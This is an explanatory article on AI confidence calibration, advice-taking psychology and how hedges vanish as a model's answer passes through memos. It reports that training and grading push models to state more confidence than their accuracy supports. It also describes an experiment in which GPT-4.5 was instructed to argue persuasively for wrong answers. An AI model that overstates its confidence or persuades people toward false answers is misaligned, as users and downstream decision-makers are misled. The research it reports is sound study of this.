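# How an AI's stated confidence passes through chains of people

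## Basic terms for advice, confidence and chains

People who ask a language model questions often pass the answers on to others, who act on them without having seen the original. How sure the model sounded can be passed on with the answer or lost along the way. Most of what researchers know about this comes from the psychology of advice, and the usual measure of honest confidence comes from weather forecasting.

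In a fictional example, a planning analyst at a manufacturer asks a model how many replacement pumps customers will order next year. The model answers 163, with 90% confidence that the true figure will be within ten of that. It gives two reasons: orders have risen for three years, and two large contracts are due for renewal, which it assumes will go through. The analyst, who had 150 in mind, settles on 155 and writes a memo. A manager condenses that memo and several others into one page. A director reads the page and sets the production budget.

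A chain is a sequence of people like this, in which each receives the advice from the one before. An implementer is anyone in the chain who acts on the model's advice or passes it to someone who will, whether or not they know it came from a model. Four things move along the chain, and they can become separated at any link.

| | Claim | Stated confidence | Reasons | Named source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
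| Model's answer | 163 pumps | 90% sure, within ten | Rising orders; contracts assumed to renew | The model |
| Analyst's memo | 155 pumps | "very likely" | Rising orders | The analyst, with AI support |
| Manager's page | 155 pumps | No qualification | None | The planning team |

The claim changed once and then stayed the same. The stated confidence, meaning how sure a speaker or model says it is in numbers, words or tone, went from a number to a hedge (a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain) and then to a bare figure, which a busy reader may well take as settled. The analyst also made a less obvious error at the first link. The model's 90% applied to a range from 153 to 173, but the analyst said "very likely" about orders landing near 155, and nobody had worked out how likely that was. The manager never saw the assumption about the contracts, which the director could have used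 to judge when to stop relying on the figure.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. Keeping an AI's stated confidence intact along a chain is only useful if it was well calibrated at the start. Checking calibration takes many answers, because a single 90% forecast that fails may be the one in ten expected to fail.

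| Answers | Stated confidence | Number right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | Calibrated |
| 100 | 90% | 70 | Overconfident by 20 points |
| 100 | 70% | 70 | Calibrated |

Overconfidence is stated confidence higher than actual accuracy, as in the middle row. The speaker in the bottom row knows no more than the speaker in the middle row, but the bottom speaker's numbers are much more useful to a listener.

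Current models differ in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, asked each model to rate its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band. On the clean version of the test, it gave 123 answers in that band with a mean stated confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5% confidence in the same band and was right 95% of the time. In the version with buried evidence, its accuracy fell to 89% but its stated confidence barely changed. A user who has learned how far to trust one model's "95% sure" therefore cannot assume the same of another model, or of the same model on a harder task.

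The standard way to put a single number on this goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not game. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it and averages over all the answers. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the overconfident speaker in the middle row:

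Brier score = [70 × (0.9 − 1)² + 30 × (0.9 − 0)²] / 100 = (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25

If the same speaker had said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. Saying 50% to everything also gives 0.25, so by this measure the overconfidence cancelled the whole benefit of being right 70 times in 100. Nearly all of the speaker's 0.25 comes from the 30 wrong answers. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2.) Brier wrote that a forecaster who claims certainty without the skill to back it "is fooling nobody but himself". That is true where somebody keeps score, but in an office often nobody does.

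The Brier score combines two abilities, stating the right level of confidence and telling likely successes from likely failures. A model can have the second without the first. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a frontier model estimate its own chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures. Its mean estimate was 0.617 and its actual success rate was 0.103, for a Brier score of 0.351. A forecast of 10.3% on every problem would have scored better, at about 0.09. The model's estimates still ranked the problems better than chance. When a solved problem was paired at random with an unsolved one, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Someone who sees the full list of estimates can use that order to decide where to start, but someone who receives a single estimate in a memo gets an inflated number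 and has nothing to compare it with.

A generally competent model can still be poorly calibrated, so its calibration has to be checked separately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a calibrated guesser would get.

### The judge-advisor experiment

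Calibration describes the speaker. To find out what a listener does with advice, psychologists mostly use the judge-advisor experiment, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) counts among the most common designs in the field. It has three steps:

1. A participant, the judge, reads a question with a numerical answer and gives a first estimate.
2. The judge sees an estimate from an advisor, which may be another person, a group or an algorithm.
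3. The judge gives a final estimate and is free to use the advice or ignore it.

Yaniv (2004) ran a typical version in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events from the past 300 years. They then answered the same questions again, this time seeing their first answer beside an advisor's estimate, which the computer drew at random from 50 that other students had given earlier. The students didn't learn the correct answers during the session, but they earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

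The main result of such an experiment is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The pump forecast uses the numbers from a worked example in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022). The analyst first estimated 150, received advice of 163 and settled on 155. That is a move of 5 out of a possible 13, so the weight on the advice is 5 / 13 = 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 means the judge moved halfway towards it, and 1 means the judge adopted it. Rearranging the formula gives the final estimate as a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate: 0.38 × 163 + 0.62 × 150 ≈ 155.

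Averaging the two estimates is often a good policy when the judge and advisor are about equally knowledgeable. In Yaniv's sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, the judge first estimates 1905 and the advisor suggests 1830. The average is 1867 or 1868, close to the true date of 1869. Judges typically stay much closer to their own number. Researchers call this egocentric discounting, which means favouring one's own first estimate and giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

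The ratio makes sense only when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, which was true in over 95% of Yaniv's cases. It also becomes erratic when the first estimate and the advice are close together. If the model's estimate had been 151 and the analyst had still moved to 155, the weight would be 5. Experimenters handle this in different ways. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with advice from AI systems and a human expert, left out gaps of less than five units and limited the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. This gave an average weight of 0.44 for the human expert. A pooled estimate, which gives more influence to rounds with wide gaps, gave 0.55. Small differences between studies may therefore come from how the weight was calculated.

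An average weight can also fit almost none of the people it is averaged over. Himmelstein and Budescu found the same three-peaked distribution in three data sets, with some judges declining the advice, some adopting it whole, and the rest compromising. A mean of 0.25 could come from four people who each move a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from three who don't move and one who adopts it whole. The difference may not matter much for a crowd, but a link in a chain is usually one person, and the next recipient gets none of the model's answer if that person declines it and all of it if they adopt it.

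The weight of advice has a larger gap when the question is confidence, because it does not measure how sure the judge is. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which advice close to the judge's first estimate often left the estimate unchanged but made the judge more confident in it. If the model in the pump case had answered 151 and the analyst had stayed at 150, the weight of advice would be zero. The memo might still have been firmer than it would have been without the model, because a second opinion seemed to agree.

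Some experimenters therefore ask about confidence directly. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave a new prediction and confidence rating. Yes-or-no answers have no distance to divide by, so changes in confidence and switches between answers measure the AI's influence instead.

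None of these designs requires the judge to pass anything on to someone else. The analyst is a judge when reading the model's answer and an advisor when writing the memo, but the standard experiment covers only the role of judge.

### How authority can grow without a lie

Authority is the weight a recipient gives a claim because of who appears to back it. When 155 reaches the director, the planning team appears to back it, but the figure is one model's answer, which one analyst adjusted by feel. Nobody has deceived anyone. The analyst considered the figure and takes responsibility for it, the manager cut the memo for length, and the director gives the forecast the weight a department's forecasts normally deserve.

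Listeners tend to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which adds to the effect. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes this confidence heuristic, in which knowing the answer makes a speaker sound sure, and sounding sure persuades other people. The shortcut works as long as confidence comes from knowledge. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice raised participants' confidence and lowered their accuracy, so even a sincere first user may sound surer than they should. If the director then checks the number with the sales department, and sales took it from the same memo, their agreement looks like independent support. This is false corroboration, which means counting several reports as independent when they all come from one source.

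Chains of people in offices leave few traces, but scientific papers cite one another publicly, so researchers can follow a claim from one paper to the next. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) mapped 242 papers about a claimed cause of a muscle disease and studied how selective citation, amplification and invention affected which papers came to count as authorities. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) used 3,693 documents to trace two figures that open many papers on water and food, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of its freshwater withdrawals. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data, and between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended in a document that had no data or didn't contain the number at all. On the available data, the true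 share could be anywhere from 18% to 50% for crops and from 45% to 90% for withdrawals.

Puy and colleagues also tracked changes in hedging. One paper gave a flat 40% and cited a source that had "40–45%". Citation alone turned a qualified claim into a plain fact on 9% of paths, while plain facts gained qualifications on about 8%. These changes nearly cancelled out, but the figures still became common knowledge because each new citation added another respectable source supporting them. So a claim's authority can grow without any overall rise in stated confidence. The study covered scholars citing papers over decades, and a chain of memos may behave differently.

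The clearest examples of doubts being lost come from hierarchies. CAIB, the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, observed that information gets "rolled-up", abbreviated and simplified as it moves up an organisation, and that weak signals drop out of memos and presentations. The engineers' briefing on possible damage from a foam strike took 40 minutes even after they had shortened it, while the mission's managers got a three-minute item. A line at the very bottom of one slide said that the debris was, by one estimate, 640 times larger than anything in the data the damage model was based on.

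### Two opposed expectations

The judge-advisor experiments suggest that if each person moves only part of the way towards the advice they receive, the model's answer should have less influence at each link and little by the end of a long chain. The memos, citations and briefings suggest the opposite. If people leave out doubts, reasons and the name of the original source each time they repeat a claim, the last person should receive a plainer claim from a more respectable speaker and give it more weight than the first person did.

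Both expectations can hold at once, because the first concerns the claim and the second concerns the doubts around it. In the pump case, the claim moved from 163 towards the analyst's own estimate of 150, and the doubts disappeared. Which expectation prevails for the last person in the chain depends a good deal on whether that person already had an estimate. Every judge in the laboratory has one, because the experimenter asks for it before showing the advice. A director who has never thought about pump orders has no estimate to defend, so the figure on the page may become the only one they have.

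## Why language models state more confidence than their accuracy supports

The model in the pump example generated its 90% confidence figure as text, like the rest of its answer. A developer can get two other measures of confidence from the same model, and they often differ from the stated percentage. Training affects the three measures differently, which explains much of the overconfidence.

### Three signals that can disagree

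A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token it could write next. These probabilities are the first signal of its confidence. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the whole answer has probability 0.36. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, here 0.6, so that long answers don't score badly just for being long. Either figure measures how likely the model was to write those words at that point in the text, which can be very different from the chance that the answer is true.

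A model's measured confidence depends a lot on the prompt that precedes its answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for both an answer and a probability. Although the answers were the same, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt.

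The second signal is agreement, meaning how often the model gives the same answer to a repeated question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have got a precise date and no sign that it was a guess.

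A model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee accuracy. According to the literature review in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), some researchers therefore compare answers from different models, because these often err in different ways. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simpler check in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They had four frontier models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers conflicted. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to about 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

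The third signal is the percentage a model reports when asked, and it is the only one most users can see. Models tend to round it, as people do. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports, compared with 61% for models that reason at length before answering.

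Researchers disagree about whether stated percentages are better or worse than token probabilities. A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found the percentages less reliable and more prone to overconfidence, but Michael and colleagues found them often slightly better calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama models. Token probabilities are hard to interpret partly because a model that reasons in writing may already have written "the answer should be C", which makes C almost certain to follow, whether or not it is right. In Kim and Kang's data, changing the prompt used to read the token probabilities changed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. In small models, the stated percentage can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum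 confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### Calibrated predictions can still be false

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. If a model systematically put too much probability on the texts it rated most likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training would normally make such a simple correction. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. It was less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.

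A calibrated predictor still produces falsehoods. Text about a person's birthday normally contains a date, so a pretrained model will supply one even if it has no basis for choosing it. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of this work, stresses that a finished model can avoid such errors by abstaining when uncertain. But the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining.

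### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. On these tests, a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has probability p of being right, then:

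expected score for answering = p − L × (1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so it scores better than guessing on average when a guess's expected score is negative. This happens when the penalty L for a wrong answer is greater than p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the guess is right. The penalty must exceed about 0.43 for a 30% guess and 9 for a 90% guess. A test designer who wants models to answer only above some threshold t can therefore set L = t / (1 − t).

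| Penalty for an error | Answer only if surer than | Expected score at 30% | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 preprint lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the 2026 article has 3.)

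Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

Penalizing errors can change model rankings substantially. In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the same 4,326 questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly all of them, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%, getting 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When the researchers told both models that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

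In the same article, researchers tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would adjust when told how errors and abstentions would be scored. The models generally abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

That is strong evidence of overconfidence on obscure facts but weaker evidence about its cause, because the researchers changed the instructions given to trained models, not the training itself. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. Its experiments added a reward for abstaining during training, and moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger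 models.

### Reward models that prefer assurance

Many requests have no answer key, so developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model can then learn to score confident answers higher.

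Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, showed that reward models of the time were biased toward high stated confidence. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when the dataset marked the answer as inferior. The researchers also found that models' stated confidence was fairly spread out before preference training and bunched near the top of the scale afterwards.

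Preference datasets generally contained no stated confidence scores, so the reward models had probably learned to favor assured language and then applied that preference to scores they had rarely seen. The experiment didn't test the human raters. To correct the bias, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further on pairs that ranked a good answer higher when it stated high confidence and a bad answer higher when it stated low confidence. On school mathematics problems, this cut a Llama 3 model's expected calibration error by 6.4 points compared with ordinary preference training, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. (Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within bands of similar confidence.) These experiments all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they show how preference training can inflate confidence, but not how much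 it does so in today's largest models.

### Adding a calibration score to the reward

A more direct remedy is to grade the stated percentage along with the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% scores 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81. Lowering the confidence on the wrong answer to 10% raises its score to −0.01.

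Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the answer earns 0.6 on average, whatever confidence the model states. With the Brier term, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 95% earns 0.24. In general, stating the true chance p of being right earns p² on average.

The reward doesn't favor deliberately wrong answers given with 0% confidence, even though they are perfectly calibrated. Such an answer earns 0, while an answer with probability p of being right, stated with honest confidence, earns p² on average. This result depends on the scoring rule. If the logarithmic score, another standard rule, replaced the Brier term, an honest 30% answer would earn −0.31 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error.

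Damani and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed paragraphs needed to answer some of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
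|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the middle row, the model with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA and 46% of the time elsewhere, and its calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.46. A model with the same error rates that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have the same calibration errors. The model's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The reward did not depend on the stated percentage, so the percentage carried almost no information.

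The Brier term nearly removed the problem on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. But the improved model still had a large average gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, and it sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in three other small open models, where Brier-type rewards mostly produced less overconfidence than rewards for correctness alone.

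### Gaps measured in 2026

Measurements published in 2026 range from severe overconfidence to mild underconfidence. The first row below comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, and the other two come from Michael and colleagues.

| Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Questions with buried evidence, 118 answers in the top confidence band | 98.4% | 81.4% | +17 |
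| Six chat models, 2024–25 | Predicting age at death, 751 questions | 66.5% | 52.8% | +14 |
| Five reasoning models, 2025 | The same 751 questions | 53.5% | 54.2% | −1 |

How researchers choose their questions affects the gap they measure between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For their test on open conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues had the model pick problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. A list chosen this way will tend to include problems whose difficulty the model underestimated. Everyday questions aren't selected this way.

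Overconfidence also depends on the difficulty of the task. Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. The pattern is clearest in the age-at-death test, where only the difficulty changes. Each model received a person's sex and minimum age, predicted the age at death, and stated the chance that its prediction was within a given number of years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. The models' mean confidence was 34% for a margin of one year, when the true chance was 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, when the true chance was 92%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true chance did, as also happens with people.

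The pump forecast is also a single number with a margin around it. If the result applies here, a model's 90% is least trustworthy when the margin is narrow for the quantity being estimated. A margin of ten pumps either side of 163 is fairly narrow for next year's orders.

Some current models are well calibrated or too cautious. On the 200 multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model at 82.7%, also scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard reasoning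 setting (0.117) than at its low one (0.141).

A model's high stated confidence can also be trustworthy even when its lower confidence levels are less reliable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an overall calibration error of 0.12 on proof tasks for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, while Gemini 3.1's was still 0.12.

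Subtracting 15 points from every stated percentage would bring GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence close to its actual accuracy, but it would make Claude Opus 4.6's percentages less accurate.

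## How people weigh advice and the confidence it comes with

The harm from a model's overconfidence depends on how much weight people give its answers. In experiments with human advisors, people have usually moved their answers only 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice. Results from experiments with AI seem to contradict each other. In one, students kept following an AI that had argued only for wrong answers. In another, fact-checkers would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more closely.

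### How far people move towards advice

In a cue-learning task run by Harvey and Fischer (1997), participants learned to predict an outcome from a set of clues. They moved 20% to 30% of the way towards an advisor's estimate, according to Yaniv and Milyavsky's summary in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found similar discounting when people estimated the dates of historical events. Their participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but discounted both. In a later experiment with 30 students and 15 dates, Yaniv found a mean weight of advice of 0.27, and 28 of the students averaged below 0.5.

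A formula from statistics shows when such low weights would be right. If the judge's and the advisor's errors are independent, and neither person tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is:

best weight of advice = J² / (J² + A²)

Here J is the typical size of the judge's errors and A is the typical size of the advisor's. If J and A are equal, the best weight is 0.5. A weight of 0.27 is right only if the advisor's errors are about 1.6 times as large as the judge's. Yaniv's students had no reason to expect that, because their advisors were other students. One opinion from a randomly chosen fellow student still cut their error by about 20%, but giving it more weight would have cut their error further.

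Discounting advice hurts accuracy more when there are several advisors. Yaniv and Milyavsky showed students two, four or eight estimates from other students, and the students largely ignored the estimates furthest from their own. Dropping estimates can improve accuracy, but only if the judge drops those furthest from the group's consensus. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe how people also give all their advisors together about the same weight whether there are two or eight. Eight independent opinions contain much more information than two, so they should move the judge further.

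A mean weight near 0.3 rarely describes what anyone did on a particular question, partly because people differ in how they use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu found a distribution with three peaks, with separate groups of people declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people either averaged the two estimates or chose one of them in about two thirds of the decisions studied. One person can also switch between strategies. A student who adopted the advice on four of Yaniv's 15 questions and ignored it on the other 11 would have a mean weight of 0.27, the same as the average for the whole group.

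Soll and Larrick's work suggests that averaging two people's estimates is usually safer than choosing one, even when one person is somewhat more accurate. Choosing works better when one person is much more accurate and the judge can tell which. Its advantage is then even larger if the two share the same bias, since averaging cannot remove an error that both make.

### Why people favour their own estimate

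Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. The analyst remembers why 150 pumps seemed right, but an advisor who says only "163" gives no supporting evidence. People who know more about a subject should therefore discount advice more, because they can recall more reasons for their own view, and Yaniv found that they did. He also found that people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own estimate. If Yaniv's explanation is right, an advisor that gives detailed reasons should have more influence than one that gives only a number, and language models give reasons with almost every answer.

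Another explanation is that people think they are better judges than others. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared the two accounts. Participants either revised their own estimate after seeing another person's or combined the estimates of two other people, and both groups received identical feedback on the estimates' accuracy. Those revising their own estimate often ignored the advice, while those combining two strangers' estimates averaged them. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither access to reasons nor belief in one's own superior judgment adequately explained the difference.

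People adjust to the quality of their advisors. In the same research, participants estimated how many points basketball teams scored per game, using other statistics about the teams. Those with better advisors took more advice than those with worse ones. But participants gave their own estimates more weight than the advice, even when their advisors were more accurate than they were.

Discounting advice might also be sensible caution. Outside the laboratory, advisors can be careless, badly informed or dishonest, and a person who always averaged their own estimate with the advice would be harmed by it. Jaquiery, in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, tested this idea with computer simulations of evolution. Each population had 1,000 agents and evolved for 100 generations. In every generation, each agent made 60 decisions by combining its own estimate with another agent's advice. The more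 accurate agents had more offspring, which inherited their parent's weighting, occasionally with a small random change. The agents began by putting a weight of 0.45 on their own estimates and 0.55 on advice.

When all advice was honest and as good as the agent's own estimate, the population drifted slowly towards equal weights. In other versions, discounting evolved quickly:

- **Misleading advice.** Advisors occasionally gave an extreme answer in the wrong direction. When this happened in just 0.6% to 0.9% of cases, agents evolved to put 70% to 80% of the weight on their own estimates, as people do in experiments. At those rates, more than half of the agents would never have received any misleading advice.
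- **Noisy advice.** Advisors were honest but less accurate. Errors about 30% larger than the agent's own were enough to produce the same 70% to 80%.
- **Mismatched confidence.** All the agents were honest and equally able, but half of them exaggerated their confidence and half did not. Each agent interpreted advice as if the advisor used the same scale. Discounting evolved here too, because agents could not tell how confident their advisors really were.

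The exact figures should be read with caution, because the simulated agents discounted advice more than its noise alone would justify. By the formula above, advice with 30% larger errors deserves a weight of 0.37. The simulations also show that a habit of discounting advice could have been useful, but not that people have inherited one. Such a habit would still fit what Soll and Mannes found, since someone who combines two strangers' estimates has equal reason to distrust both, which makes averaging them a natural choice.

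The mismatched-confidence version is close to the situation of people who use several AI models. The audit of question-answering systems showed that "95% sure" from one model can mean something quite different from "95% sure" from another. A user who doesn't know which kind of model they are using has good reason to give its advice a little less weight, even if every model reports its confidence as accurately as it can.

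Laboratory experiments mostly remove the dangers of trusting advice too much. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that they also have to function in a world where too much trust can do great harm. Their reluctance to take advice looks like an error in an experiment but may be a reasonable habit in everyday life.

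### Confidence as a substitute for a track record

People who use the confidence heuristic discount confident advice less. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found that decision-makers trusted confident advisors more and were more likely to follow their advice. In an experiment by Price and Stone (2004), people choosing between two financial advisors tended to prefer the one who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that advisor was overconfident.

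Confident people can lose their advantage in credibility once others discover a mistake. Tenney and colleagues had people judge the credibility of witnesses in a fictional trial. At first, a witness who was confident about everything seemed more credible. But after an error came to light, people put more faith in a witness who had been unsure about the mistaken detail, because that witness seemed to know the limits of their knowledge. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisors' reputations formed quickly and were easier to lose than to gain.

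An advisor can admit uncertainty without losing influence. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated how sure the advisor seems from how certain the advice itself is, which earlier studies had often mixed together. People gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were "not sure", but not to advisors who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. A forecaster can therefore confidently say that there is a 70% chance of rain. For the pump forecast, "between 140 and 185, most likely about 163" may well be more persuasive than "163, but I'm not sure", although both convey uncertainty.

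Confidence matters most to recipients who have no record of the advisor's accuracy to check it against. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, note that even without any information about accuracy, recipients can tell very good advisors from very bad ones, probably because very bad advice looks implausible. An advisor who dates the US constitution to 1450, for example, is obviously unreliable. Plausible errors are much harder to catch, and language models' errors are usually plausible.

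Without feedback, people may also treat agreement as evidence that an advisor is reliable. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them. This works reasonably well for people who are usually right, since a good advisor will often agree with them, but it also leads people who are wrong to trust advisors who share their mistake.

### An AI that is always wrong

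*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn whether to trust an AI they can talk to. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer.

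On the first four questions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share who switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Form of advice | Correct answers shown | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
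|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant very unsure | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant very unsure | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and right | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Participant sure and right | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Participant sure and right | One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

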